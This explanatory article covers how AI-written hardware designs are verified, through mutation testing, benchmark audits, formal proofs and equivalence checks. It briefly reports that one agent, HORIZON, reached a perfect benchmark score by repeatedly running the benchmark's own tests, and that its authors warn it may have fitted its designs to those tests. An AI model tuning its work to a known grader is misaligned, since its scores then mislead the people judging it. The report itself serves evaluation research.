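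No testbench can detect the last mutant, because storing an input equal to max changes nothing and the mutant behaves exactly like the original. Such equivalent mutants lower the detection rate unfairly, but they can be hard to recognise in a larger design.

A testbench's coverage can also differ from its fault detection rate in realistic work. In *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write testbenches, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one with 100% line, condition, branch and toggle coverage that detected only 80% of the planted faults. On another task, its testbench had 88.3% toggle coverage and detected every planted fault.

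### An audit of a public benchmark

RTLLM v2.0 is a widely used set of 50 small design tasks, each with a description, a reference design and a testbench. Researchers give a language model the description and count how often its RTL passes the testbench, usually without checking how good the testbench is. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) used mutation testing to measure the quality of these testbenches.

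The audit first ran each reference design, unchanged, through its own testbench. Four of the 50 did not pass. Two used features that the open-source simulator doesn't support. In a third, the testbench read a clock signal at the same instant the design changed it, and Verilog does not define which comes first. The fourth, a divider, gave a wrong answer for 123 divided by 123.

For the other 46, the program planted a fault wherever it could apply one of its standard changes. It reversed comparisons and shift directions, inverted outputs and logic operations, and made registers keep their old values when they should have updated. It ran the mutants one at a time, because a simulation slowed by a busy machine can time out and be mistaken for a detection. A mutant that timed out got one longer attempt, and a second timeout counted against the testbench.

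The testbenches detected 440 of 775 planted faults (57%), and the median rate per design was 74%. Bhadra set a minimum of 95%, which 33 of the 46 testbenches (72%) missed. The other 13 detected every fault. The choice of 95% is a judgment call, but half of the testbenches would also miss a minimum of 75%. Detection rates were lowest for the larger designs. The median was 100% in the third of designs with the fewest planted faults and 61% in the third with the most.

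Three testbenches detected none of the faults in their designs. The one for an 8-bit adder passed a version with an inverted sum, the only mutant the program had made of that design. The one for a square-wave generator missed all six faults, including inverted outputs. The one for an edge detector missed all ten, but these were all registers that failed to update, so it may be able to detect other kinds of fault.

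The percentages depend on the kinds of fault planted. Nearly half of the 775 faults were registers that kept their old value. The testbenches missed 80% of inverted bitwise operations but only 12% of one common type of inverted output, so a different mix would have changed the percentages. Bhadra also did not remove equivalent mutants, so the true detection rates could be somewhat higher. Counting timeouts against the testbenches made little difference, putting only one more testbench below the floor.

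The audit's weakest point is the comparison with Bhadra's own suite of 60 tasks, which he built to validate the method. AI assistants drafted most of the suite, and he reviewed the drafts. An earlier version of the paper claimed that all 60 testbenches reached 95%, but he later found that the program had left out 72 mutants that he had judged equivalent. When he ran them, the existing testbenches detected 36, so at least half of those judgements were wrong. The number of testbenches that reached 95% fell to 49.

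An outside reviewer then found that the program also credited testbenches with catching faults that had merely stopped the design from compiling, or that only a formal proof had caught. Correcting this lowered the number of testbenches that clear the floor to 46. The reviewer also found a worse bug. If the hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed with the same setup error, and the program reported a perfect score. Bhadra had also revised ten of the testbenches after seeing their results. Before the revision, their median detection rate was 77.5%, close to RTLLM's 74%, and only three of the ten now clear the floor. Of the 50 he never revised in response to results, 43 clear it, but most of the work on them took place in a project that already had the 95% target, while RTLLM had no such target.

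All of these errors made the suite look better than it was. Bhadra deserves credit for publishing them, but they are also a reason for caution about the audit of RTLLM, which uses much of the same software. The audit is a preprint by one person, who wrote the program, approved the reference designs and analysed the results. He used one simulator and did not inspect most of the 320 surviving mutants. He repeated nine designs and got identical results, so the measurement is repeatable, but it could still be wrong. The findings about individual designs are more reliable than the 72% because anyone can check them, for example by inverting the adder's sum and running the public testbench.

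### What pass rates say about AI-written RTL

The 32-billion-parameter model in *RTL-Interact* (2026) solves 77.2% of RTLLM tasks at the first attempt. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA agent called HORIZON solves all of them. The audit suggests that some of these passing designs are wrong, but it doesn't show how many, because Bhadra did not retest AI-written designs with stronger testbenches, and a model's mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than planted ones.

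Scores also depend on test conditions that have little to do with circuit design. On Bhadra's own suite, GPT-5 solved 28 of 60 tasks when he limited each answer to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), and 43 when he raised the limit to 16,384. It moved from fifth place to first among seven models, although a few other conditions had also changed between the runs. More than half of all failures at the higher limit came from one strict rule that rejected designs before simulation if they triggered warnings about mismatched signal widths, though some of those designs may have worked.

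*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark, NVIDIA's CVDP. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and 783 were kept after quality checks. The problems include completing and modifying RTL, finding bugs, and writing testbenches. In most cases a test program simulates the submitted design and checks whether it passes, and the model sees neither this program nor the reference solution. At launch in June 2025, the best model solved 34% of the code-generation problems meant to be solved in a single response.

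By March 2026, the best score had risen to 58.6%, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026). The improvement is smaller than it looks. The paper's percentages are consistent with testing only the 302 problems that need no commercial simulator, which would exclude writing testbenches, one of the hardest tasks for the launch models. On the remaining categories, Pinckney and colleagues' results work out at about 43% for the best model in 2025.

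Yubeaton and colleagues found that the leading models solved between 42% and 46% of the separate set of problems designed for agents when they could use tools. In most failures, the agent finished normally but submitted Verilog that didn't work. Gemini ran a simulation in 27% of its successful attempts but only 8% of its unsuccessful ones. Simulation may have helped it catch errors, though the easier problems may also have been easier to simulate. Newer models may well do better.

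Making several attempts helps if the correct one can be identified. *RTL-Interact* reports a pass rate on CVDP of 48.7% for one attempt, and 68.9% when at least one of five attempts has to pass. However, an agent has to choose which design to submit without the hidden test program. In *Kolpona* (2026), on problems that involve writing RTL from a specification, a single agent solved 52.9%, and at least one candidate was correct for 71.8%. Voting among the candidates solved 61.5%, which means that on about one problem in ten the agents had produced a passing design but a different one was selected. Further stages of checking lowered the 61.5% slightly.

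HORIZON scored 100% on CVDP across nine categories, up from 23.9% after its first round. After every revision, it ran the benchmark's own test program and used the error messages to try again, for up to 82 rounds. Yu and colleagues warn that the agent may have fitted its designs to those tests instead of the specification. The score shows that the agent can repair a design until a known test passes, but it isn't comparable with scores from models that never saw the test results. Yu and colleagues recommend letting agents debug with one set of tests and scoring them on another. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026) takes a similar approach on RTLLM. Its agent writes its own tests, and the official testbench only scores the final design.

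Nobody outside NVIDIA can tell how strict CVDP's test programs are. Bhadra tried to audit them with mutation testing, which plants faults in a correct design and checks whether the tests catch them, but could not because NVIDIA withholds its reference solutions to keep them out of training data. In July, *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* (Berke, 2026) announced a public leaderboard for CVDP that marks independently verified results. Verification confirms the score, but a weak test would give the same score again. NVIDIA could run the mutation tests itself and publish the detection rates without revealing the solutions.

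## Proving that the logic meets its specification

Formal verification checks a circuit for every input it can receive under stated assumptions, rather than for a sample of inputs. Engineers write each requirement as an assertion, a precise statement about the circuit's signals over time. A tool turns the circuit and the assertion into a logical formula, then searches for values that would violate the assertion. If none exist, the circuit meets the requirement under those assumptions, even for inputs that nobody thought to test.

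### From a circuit to a formula

A three-bit counter can hold any number from 0 to 7. This one should count from 0 to 5 and then start again at 0:

```
if (reset)           count <= 0;
else if (count == 5) count <= 0;
else                 count <= count + 1;
```

The assertion is that count never equals 7. The tool first translates the code into equations for single bits. Call the bits of count c2, c1 and c0 (worth 4, 2 and 1), and call their values after the next tick n2, n1 and n0. With reset off, the equations are:

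```
wrap = c2 and (not c1) and c0
n0   = not c0
n1   = (c1 xor c0) and (not wrap)
n2   = (c2 xor (c1 and c0)) and (not wrap)
```

The operation xor gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The signal wrap is 1 only when count is 5 (101 in binary), and it resets the count to 0. Otherwise the equations add 1 to the count.

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes equations like these and finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Suppose an engineer wants to know which count comes just before 7, so n2, n1 and n0 must all be 1. Since n0 is 1, c0 must be 0, and wrap must also be 0 because it needs c0 to be 1. With c0 and wrap both 0, n1 can be 1 only if c1 is 1, and n2 can be 1 only if c2 is 1. The previous count is therefore 110, or 6.

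Here the equations forced every value. In a larger formula, the solver has to guess a value when nothing more follows. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and adds a rule that excludes the combination that failed. One such rule can eliminate a huge number of cases, although in hard problems the rules exclude very little.

### Looking a fixed number of cycles ahead

Bounded model checking looks for a violation that the circuit can reach from its starting state in k ticks. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) gives the formula, in which s0 to sk are the circuit's states at successive ticks and ∧ means "and":

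I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ T(sk−1, sk) ∧ ¬P(sk)

The first part requires s0 to be a legal starting state, which for the counter means 0. Each T requires one state to follow from the one before, so it is another copy of the bit equations. The last part requires the assertion to fail in the final state. The tool tries k = 0, then 1, then 2, and the solver can reuse rules it learned at shorter lengths.

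If the designer had forgotten the line that wraps the counter at 5, the counter would run up to 7 and break the assertion on the seventh tick. A search of six cycles finds no violation in either this faulty counter or the correct one. At k = 7, the solver finds values that satisfy the formula for the faulty counter. These values are a counterexample, a complete run from reset to the violation.

"No violation within N cycles" covers every possible input for N cycles but nothing afterwards, which *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) describes as the method's main problem. The correct counter returns to 0 after six ticks, so a tool that detected the repeat could stop there and report the assertion as proved. This rarely works for large circuits, because a run can be very long before it repeats a state. A register that can load any 32-bit value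 can reach any of them in one tick, but it could also step through more than four billion values before repeating one.

### Proof by induction

Induction can prove an assertion for an unlimited number of cycles. The tool checks that the assertion holds at the start, and that whenever it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. If both checks pass, the assertion holds in every cycle.

For the counter, the start holds because 0 is not 7. The step fails because it considers every state in which the assertion holds, including states the circuit can't reach. The count 6 satisfies the assertion and the next tick turns it into 7, but the correct counter never reaches 6, so the failure doesn't indicate a bug. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) describes the same difficulty in software, where an attempted proof may include negative values for a loop counter that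 is only ever positive.

An engineer can get round this by assuming more. In two-step induction, the tool assumes that the count was not 7 on two successive ticks and checks the third. A violation would have to consist of some count, then 6, then 7. The solver therefore looks for a count that leads to 6, or 110:

1. n0 is 0, so c0 is 1.
2. n1 is 1, so wrap is 0 and c1 differs from c0.
3. From lines 1 and 2, c1 is 0.
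4. n2 is 1 and c1 is 0, so c2 is 1.
5. The count is therefore 101, which makes wrap 1 and contradicts line 2.

Nothing leads to 6, so the inductive step succeeds. The proof is complete once the tool has also checked the first two counts after reset, 0 and 1. *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)* (Rocha, Ismail and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that combines three checks. It looks for a counterexample within k steps, checks whether k steps cover everything the program can do, and otherwise attempts the inductive step.

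Assuming more steps doesn't always help. If the counter had a pause input, it could stay at 6 for any number of ticks before moving to 7, so assuming more ticks without a 7 would never rule out a 7 on the next tick. To rule that out, the tool would have to exclude runs that repeat a state.

The other way is to prove a stronger claim, that the count is at most 5. The count starts at 0, each count from 0 to 4 leads to the next one, and 5 leads back to 0. One step is enough, even when the counter pauses. Since 7 is greater than 5, the original assertion follows. The stronger claim is easier to prove because it also gives the step a stronger assumption.

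Engineers call a claim like this an inductive invariant, and finding one is often the hardest part of a proof. Some tools find invariants automatically. *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) describes one method, property-directed reachability, which proves smaller facts until they form an invariant. On the counter, such a tool could start from 6, find that nothing leads to it, and add "never 6" to "never 7". Together these are equivalent to "at most 5".

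"Proved" then means that no sequence of inputs allowed by the assumptions, however long, can violate the assertion in the RTL. The proof does not cover the delays of real gates, which timing analysis has to check separately.

### What the Pentium's tests missed

In October 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) gives the example of 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, which the Pentium got wrong by about one part in 16,000. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

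The Pentium used a fast form of long division. At each step it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table, subtracted that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied the result by 4. The digits ran from −2 to 2, so a later digit could correct one that was slightly too large. The table had 2,048 entries, and five of them contained 0 instead of 2.

Random tests had little chance of finding the error. It affected about one in 9 billion random double-precision divisions, or one in every 75 minutes of continuous division on the finished chip by Pratt's estimate. Simulation before manufacture is far slower. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that full-chip simulation of the Core i7, a later processor, ran at two or three clock cycles a second. All of the simulation on a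 large server farm covered only what the real processor does in a few minutes.

Directed tests could also miss the error, because designers who think the circuit can't reach a table entry won't write a test for it or count it as a gap in coverage. Pratt calls this an Achilles' heel of testing. Intel's own testers found the error in May 1994, but the chip had been on sale since the previous year.

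Induction offers a different way to check the table. Let r be the remainder divided by the divisor. The method works as long as r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If the table supplies a digit m within 2/3 of r, then r − m lies between −2/3 and 2/3, and multiplying by 4 gives a value between −8/3 and 8/3. Each correct step therefore keeps r in range, and by induction r stays there through all 34 steps of a division. The engineer only has to prove that the table always supplies such a digit.

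With a missing entry, r could be close to 8/3 while the table gave 0. Multiplying by 4 takes r to almost 32/3, far outside the range, and the later digits can't correct it. A solver can find this case however rarely it occurs in use. Induction also covers states that people believe are unreachable but haven't proved to be. This was a nuisance for the counter, but it would have exposed the Pentium bug.

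Which check would have caught the missing entries depends on how they went missing. Intel blamed a script that left out five entries while copying the table into the chip. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the circuit under a microscope and found 16 entries missing, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that matches a mathematical mistake in the table's upper boundary. Pratt had already suspected something similar. Comparing the chip with the intended table would have revealed a copying error. But if the intended table was itself wrong, as the pattern suggests, the chip would have passed that comparison, and only trying to prove that the chip divides correctly would have exposed the mistake.

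Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, wrote that the engineers had a faulty proof for a change that made the table smaller. Shirriff doubts this, partly because the earlier processor that the table supposedly came from had no such table. Pratt still draws the general lesson that proofs checked by hand build false confidence. Intel's repair put a 2 in every unused entry, so the engineers no longer had to determine which entries could be reached. This also removed about a third of the terms in the table's circuit.

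### How proof replaced some of the testing at Intel

Intel has focused on formally verifying arithmetic since the Pentium bug, according to two of its engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). Intel first tried it on a large scale for the Pentium Pro, as a one-off research project. With the Pentium 4, it became part of normal product development. For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues made proof the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the processor that does calculations, and dropped coverage-driven testing of that part entirely.

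A single instruction there, with two 80-bit inputs, has 2^160 input combinations. The team relied mostly on symbolic simulation, which *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes as ordinary circuit simulation extended with symbols that stand for sets of values. In an adder with inputs a and b, for example, the simulator computes the lowest output bit as the formula "a0 xor b0" instead of a 0 or a 1. A tool can compare this formula with the one in the specification, which checks every pair of inputs at once.

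This works well when data flows through a pipeline in one direction. It works less well for control logic, where pipelines depend on one another and engineers had to write inductive invariants by hand. The project took about twenty person-years and covered more than 2,700 internal instructions. The team was about the size of a typical testing team for such a part, or slightly larger.

Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any part of the processor. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because proof works best on arithmetic. The figures are also Intel's own. The engineers had used ordinary simulation early in the project, and simulation of the full chip later caught two bugs that the proofs had missed. Still, the result shows that a company could rely mainly on proof for a large part of a commercial processor, at a cost close to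 that of testing.

### Comparing two versions of a circuit

Synthesis and later design steps rewrite a circuit many times, and its behavior should stay the same throughout. Equivalence checking proves that two versions behave identically. The tool joins them into one circuit, called a miter, which feeds both versions the same inputs and compares their outputs. The solver then looks for an input that violates the assertion that the outputs never differ. Hsu ran 40 programs on the netlist of his AI-designed processor but cautioned that these runs did not prove the netlist matched the RTL, which an equivalence check could do.

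If both versions have the same registers, the tool can treat the stored values as inputs and compare only the logic between them. This is fast but can raise false alarms. Suppose somebody changes the counter's test from `count == 5` to `count >= 5`. The original goes from 6 to 7 and the new version goes from 6 to 0, so the comparison reports a difference. But neither counter reaches 6 after a reset, so they behave identically, as two-step induction also proves.

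The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a list of requirements. But the check misses any mistake that the new version shares with the old one, so an exact copy of the faulty Pentium divider would pass.

This kind of check suits an AI that improves existing circuits. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to code, scores the results and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog of a matrix multiplication circuit for the TPU, Google's AI chip. The rewrite removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that was already highly optimised.

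Google DeepMind said the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly, but did not name them. Equivalence checking would be the obvious choice, since the function was not supposed to change. The TPU's designers also confirmed that the change was correct. Synthesis software later found the same saving independently. This is further evidence that the bits were unnecessary, but it also means AlphaEvolve probably added little to the final chip.

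Google DeepMind (2026) has since made larger claims, reporting that AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool in TPU design. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of the chip. This is the company's own account, and it gives no details of the circuit or of how engineers checked it. A solver could still compare a counterintuitive circuit with the old one.

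### An AI benchmark that requires equivalence

Equivalence checking can also score AI-written RTL more strictly than a testbench does. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) takes its designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures many small open designs together. Each of its 1,114 tasks removes one module from a design and gives a language model the rest. The model has no separate specification and must work out from the surrounding code what the missing module should do, then write it.

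The open-source tool Yosys then compared each new module with the original. For logic without memory, a SAT solver searched for any input that made the two modules' outputs differ. For circuits with registers, the tool also used induction over up to 30 cycles. The table shows six of the eleven models. Its last column shows partial credit for the share of a module's logic that matched, averaged over the tasks.

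| Model | Valid Verilog | Equivalent to the original | Average share of logic matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 86.8% | 23.4% | 66.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 62.4% | 14.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 13.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

All eleven were open models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The comparison with simulation should stay relevant for longer. When Ghorab and colleagues ran the designs' own testbenches on the output of three models, 95% to 97% of the valid Verilog passed. At that rate, about 83% of Qwen3-Coder's answers would pass simulation, but 23.4% passed the equivalence check.

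Much of this gap comes from poor testbenches, and better ones would reject more of the wrong designs. The median project's tests had one assert statement and exercised about 67% of the design. Only about a quarter of the projects had more than one assert statement and coverage of at least 80%.

Some of the modules that failed the equivalence check may also be correct. Before the benchmark was final, Ghorab and colleagues used the same script to compare each original module with itself, and only 1,114 of 3,062 passed. They dropped the rest, but the result shows that the script can fail even when two modules behave the same. A correct module with a different structure may be harder to prove equivalent than an identical copy. A model could also make a reasonable guess about behaviour that the rest of the design never uses, and the check would still reject the module.

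The check can also wrongly report equivalence. A completed induction would normally hold for any number of cycles, but Ghorab and colleagues describe theirs as bounded and warn that it may miss bugs that appear only after more than 30 cycles. A one-second timer on a 50 MHz clock, for instance, takes 50 million cycles to go off. For circuits with registers, a result of "equivalent" from this check is therefore weaker than an unbounded proof.

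### How a proof can mislead

A proof guarantees its conclusion only when its assumptions hold. Suppose the counter had an extra input that let other circuits load a number into it. An engineer might assume that those circuits load only numbers from 0 to 5, and the tool would again prove that the count never reaches 7. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't cover loading a 6. If another circuit does that in the finished chip, the count reaches 7 on the next tick.

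Assumptions can also contradict each other. If one requires the load signal to be on after reset and another requires it to be off, no run of the circuit satisfies both. The solver then finds no violation of any assertion, so the tool would "prove" both that the count is always 7 and that it is never 7. Engineers can catch this by having the tool find a run that satisfies every assumption.

Intel's Core i7 team tested its assumptions against the rest of the processor. Software turned each one into a checker that ran during full-chip simulation and reported any violation. Kaivola and colleagues found the checkers extremely useful and corrected many of their assumptions as a result.

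An assertion can also pass because its trigger never occurs. Engineers call such a proof vacuous. The original counter satisfies the assertion "if the count is 6, it is 0 after the next tick" because the count is never 6, even though the equations would send 6 to 7. In a real design, an assertion might require a memory to answer every request within three ticks. If the setup accidentally keeps the request signal at 0, even a memory that never answers will pass.

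A tool can check whether an assertion's trigger can ever occur by searching for a run in which it does. If the tool proves that there is no such run, an engineer needs to review the assertion. Engineers can also test assertions by planting faults, as they do with testbenches. For example, if the proof still succeeds after an engineer inverts the memory's answer signal, the assertion isn't checking that signal.

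Bounded checks can also miss errors by stopping too early. Pratt found that the Pentium's division error could not occur before the ninth of the 34 steps. A check of only the first eight steps would have passed the faulty chip, even if it covered every possible pair of numbers. Engineers therefore need a reason for the bound they choose, such as the number of cycles the circuit's longest operation takes.

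Many large blocks are never proved correct or incorrect. Each extra bit of storage doubles the number of a circuit's possible states, and multiplication and division are particularly hard to verify. If the solver runs out of time without finding a violation, it has proved nothing, however long it ran. Engineers usually split the circuit into smaller blocks and prove each one under assumptions about its neighbours. They then have to prove those assumptions and show that the blocks work together.

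The three bugs that escaped on the Core i7 show how verification can fail even when no solver gives a wrong answer. In one case, the specification left open whether the circuit should signal a particular event, so the proof succeeded despite the wrong behaviour. In another, the team had not yet verified the faulty logic when the design went to the factory. In the third, the execution cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol produced the wrong result.

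### Certificates for a proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by replaying it. A proof is harder to check because the solver is reporting that no counterexample exists. Solvers are large programs with many shortcuts for speed, and a bug could make a solver report "proved" when a counterexample does exist.

A proof certificate reduces this risk. The solver records its proof as a list of small steps while it runs, and a separate program checks that each step follows from the formula or from earlier steps. The five numbered lines that ruled out a path to 6 are a small certificate. A certificate for a large circuit may have millions of lines, but the checker can stay small because it doesn't search for the proof.

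An inductive invariant can also serve as a certificate. To accept "the count is at most 5", a checker must confirm that the claim holds at the start, that each tick preserves it, and that it excludes 7. If an AI proposed "at most 6" instead, the checker would reject it because a tick can take the count from 6 to 7.

The certificate applies only to the formula, though. If a tool translated the Verilog wrongly, or if the engineer's assumptions excluded a real case, the certificate would still pass. A customer who receives a certificate with an AI-written design should rebuild the formula from the Verilog with a separate tool and read its assumptions and assertions.

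## Who writes the specification and the tests

Simulators and proof tools compare a circuit with somebody's statement of what it should do. If the designer misunderstood the request and the test repeats the mistake, a tool that works correctly can still pass the wrong circuit.

Suppose a customer asks for a circuit that detects edges in a signal, meaning any change between 0 and 1. An AI agent takes this to mean only changes from 0 to 1. It writes RTL that outputs a 1 after each such change, then a reference model that follows the same rule. The two agree in simulation on every input the agent tries. The agent also writes an assertion that the output is 1 exactly when the signal has just gone from 0 to 1, and a proof tool confirms it for every possible sequence of inputs. The circuit still misses every change from 1 to 0, which is half of the edges.

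Language models sometimes misread the description of a design. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) describes a model that built a detector for 0-to-1 transitions when the reference design detects any edge. Misread descriptions caused most of the errors in that study that did not come from gaps in the models' knowledge of RTL. The benchmark's reference design exposed the detector error, but an agent that writes its own tests has no such reference to check against.

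If only the design or only the test is wrong, the two won't match and somebody can investigate. In an example from *VHDLSuite* (2026), one model wrote both a design and its testbench. The design was correct but failed because the model had miscalculated a constant in the testbench. The model corrected the constant only in its third round of repairs. In *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation*, Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) point out that when one model writes both the design and the test, a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. A misreading shared by the design and the test is worse, because it produces no mismatch.

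### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of the faults that got past the first, so 1% of all faults get past both.

Now suppose half of each check's misses come from one misreading that both share. Both checks then miss the same 5% of faults, and each misses another 5%, which is about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. If these other misses are independent, both checks also miss 0.95 × 0.053², or about 0.3% of all faults. The total missed by both is about 5.3%, more than five times the 1% expected if all misses were independent.

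The second check still cuts the number of missed faults roughly in half. A third check based on the same misreading would add very little, since about 5.0% of faults would still escape, compared with 0.1% for three independent checks.

N-version programming relies on different programmers making different mistakes. Several people write the same program independently, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked from one specification without communicating, and each program then went through a million automated tests. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence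 at the 99% confidence level. They limited this conclusion to the problem they had set, in a passage quoted by Jack Ganssle. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a later analysis by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault. The paper also cites Hatton, who showed that several versions can be more reliable than one even when they are not independent.

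Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 100 million runs, so a tester would need hundreds of millions of runs to check this. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

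Language models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, so two models answering at random would agree on about a third of the questions they both got wrong. Real models agreed considerably more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more errors in common, which suggests that better models won't solve the problem by themselves. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but sharing a company added only a few percentage points. Buying a second model from a different company may therefore help less than a team expects.

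*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

These two studies used exam-style questions, so their percentages don't carry over to circuits. In a hardware study, Huang and colleagues had a language model write 3,046 correct and faulty variants of 156 benchmark designs, and had the same model write testbenches to test them. They compared the results with those of their own tool, STG, which builds testbenches by fixed rules and uses a trusted reference design. In 236 cases only STG was right, and in 193 of those the model's testbench had passed a faulty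 design. About half of the variants were faulty, so the model's testbenches passed at least one faulty design in eight. STG also tries inputs more systematically, so the model's testbenches may have missed some of these faults because of poor inputs, not because the design and testbench shared a misunderstanding.

### Assertions from the specification and from the RTL

The source of an assertion affects how independent it is. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between assertions that a model writes from the specification alone and those it writes after seeing the RTL.

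A model given only the request for an edge detector may misinterpret it, but it can't copy an error from the RTL. If it is also given the faulty RTL, it can base its assertion on what the circuit does and wrongly require the output to be 1 only after a change from 0 to 1. The proof will then succeed, because the faulty circuit meets that requirement.

Assertions written from the specification alone are less likely to run than those written with the RTL, because the specification may leave out details they need. For example, a specification may require a memory to answer every request, but an assertion has to name the request and answer signals and give the number of clock ticks allowed. The RTL contains these details, and 13 of the 19 methods in the survey's comparison use it. Zheng and colleagues recommend using the RTL to settle such details without letting it override the specification's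 intent.

They also warn that proving an assertion, reaching high coverage or detecting planted faults cannot establish that the assertion expresses the intended meaning of the specification.

### Recording what existing RTL does

Sometimes copying the behaviour of the RTL is the aim. If a team trusts a circuit and asks an AI to rewrite it, a record of what the old circuit did can reveal what the rewrite broke. Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this called SVApshot, which they describe in *Will AI mess my RTL?* It works in five stages:

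1. Scripts set up the files that the proof tool needs.
2. A language model reads the RTL and a set of writing rules, then writes a first batch of assertions.
3. Scripts and the model correct the syntax. If ten attempts by the model fail, the tool removes assertions until the rest compile.
4. The model adds assertions until it produces only duplicates. The tool converts them to a standard form, so it recognises that "a and b" is the same as "b and a".
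5. A proof tool checks each assertion against the RTL. If one fails, the model gets up to five attempts to rewrite it.

The proved assertions make up the snapshot. After changing the design, engineers rerun the proofs, and any new failure points to changed behaviour. An equivalence check could do this for a rewrite that should change nothing, but a snapshot is also useful when only part of the behaviour should change, because each failure identifies a rule that no longer holds.

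Homs and colleagues tried the tool on 14 modules of up to about 400 lines. With GPT-4.1 mini, the proved assertions covered 39% to 100% of each module, with a median of about 79%. Coverage was generally higher for arithmetic units than for control logic. It could also vary greatly between models. On one multiplier, GPT-4.1 mini reached 98.9% coverage, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached 1.8%. On the six modules that three models all tried, GPT-4.1 mini repaired 27% of failing assertions on the first attempt and 43% within five attempts. A snapshot took a little over an hour on average and cost about €0.50.

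The snapshots caught both of the bugs that Homs and colleagues report. They planted a timing error in one module, and a Claude model introduced the other bug by confusing two states while restructuring a different module. The snapshots covered 86% and 96% of these modules, so these results are weak evidence that snapshots would catch bugs in a module with 40% coverage.

SVApshot assumes that the starting RTL is correct, so its repair stage can replace a correct assertion with a wrong one. Suppose the RTL is the faulty edge detector, but the model correctly infers the circuit's purpose and writes an assertion that the output is also 1 after a change from 1 to 0. The proof fails, and the tool has the model rewrite the assertion. The new version may require the output to stay at 0. If an engineer later fixes the circuit, the snapshot will then report the fix as a bug. Homs and colleagues acknowledge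 that the tool does not verify the original RTL. A team could reduce this risk by having a person review the failed assertions before the model rewrites them.

### How many bugs AI-written assertions find

*AssertLLM2*, a benchmark by Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), measures whether assertions detect faults. It contains 83 open-source designs, averaging 2,888 lines, each with a specification, a correct version and 20 versions with one planted bug each. An equivalence check removed planted changes that did not affect behaviour.

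In the main test, a model receives only the specification and writes assertions. A proof tool checks them against the correct design and keeps those it can prove. It then checks the proven assertions against each faulty version, and a bug counts as detected if at least one assertion fails. The table gives averages for the six models. "Connected logic" is the share of the design that could affect the signals in the assertions, and "logic used in proofs" is the share the proofs needed.

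| Model | Assertions proved | Connected logic | Logic used in proofs | Bugs detected, one run | Bugs detected, three runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 of 38 | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 of 20 | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 22 | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
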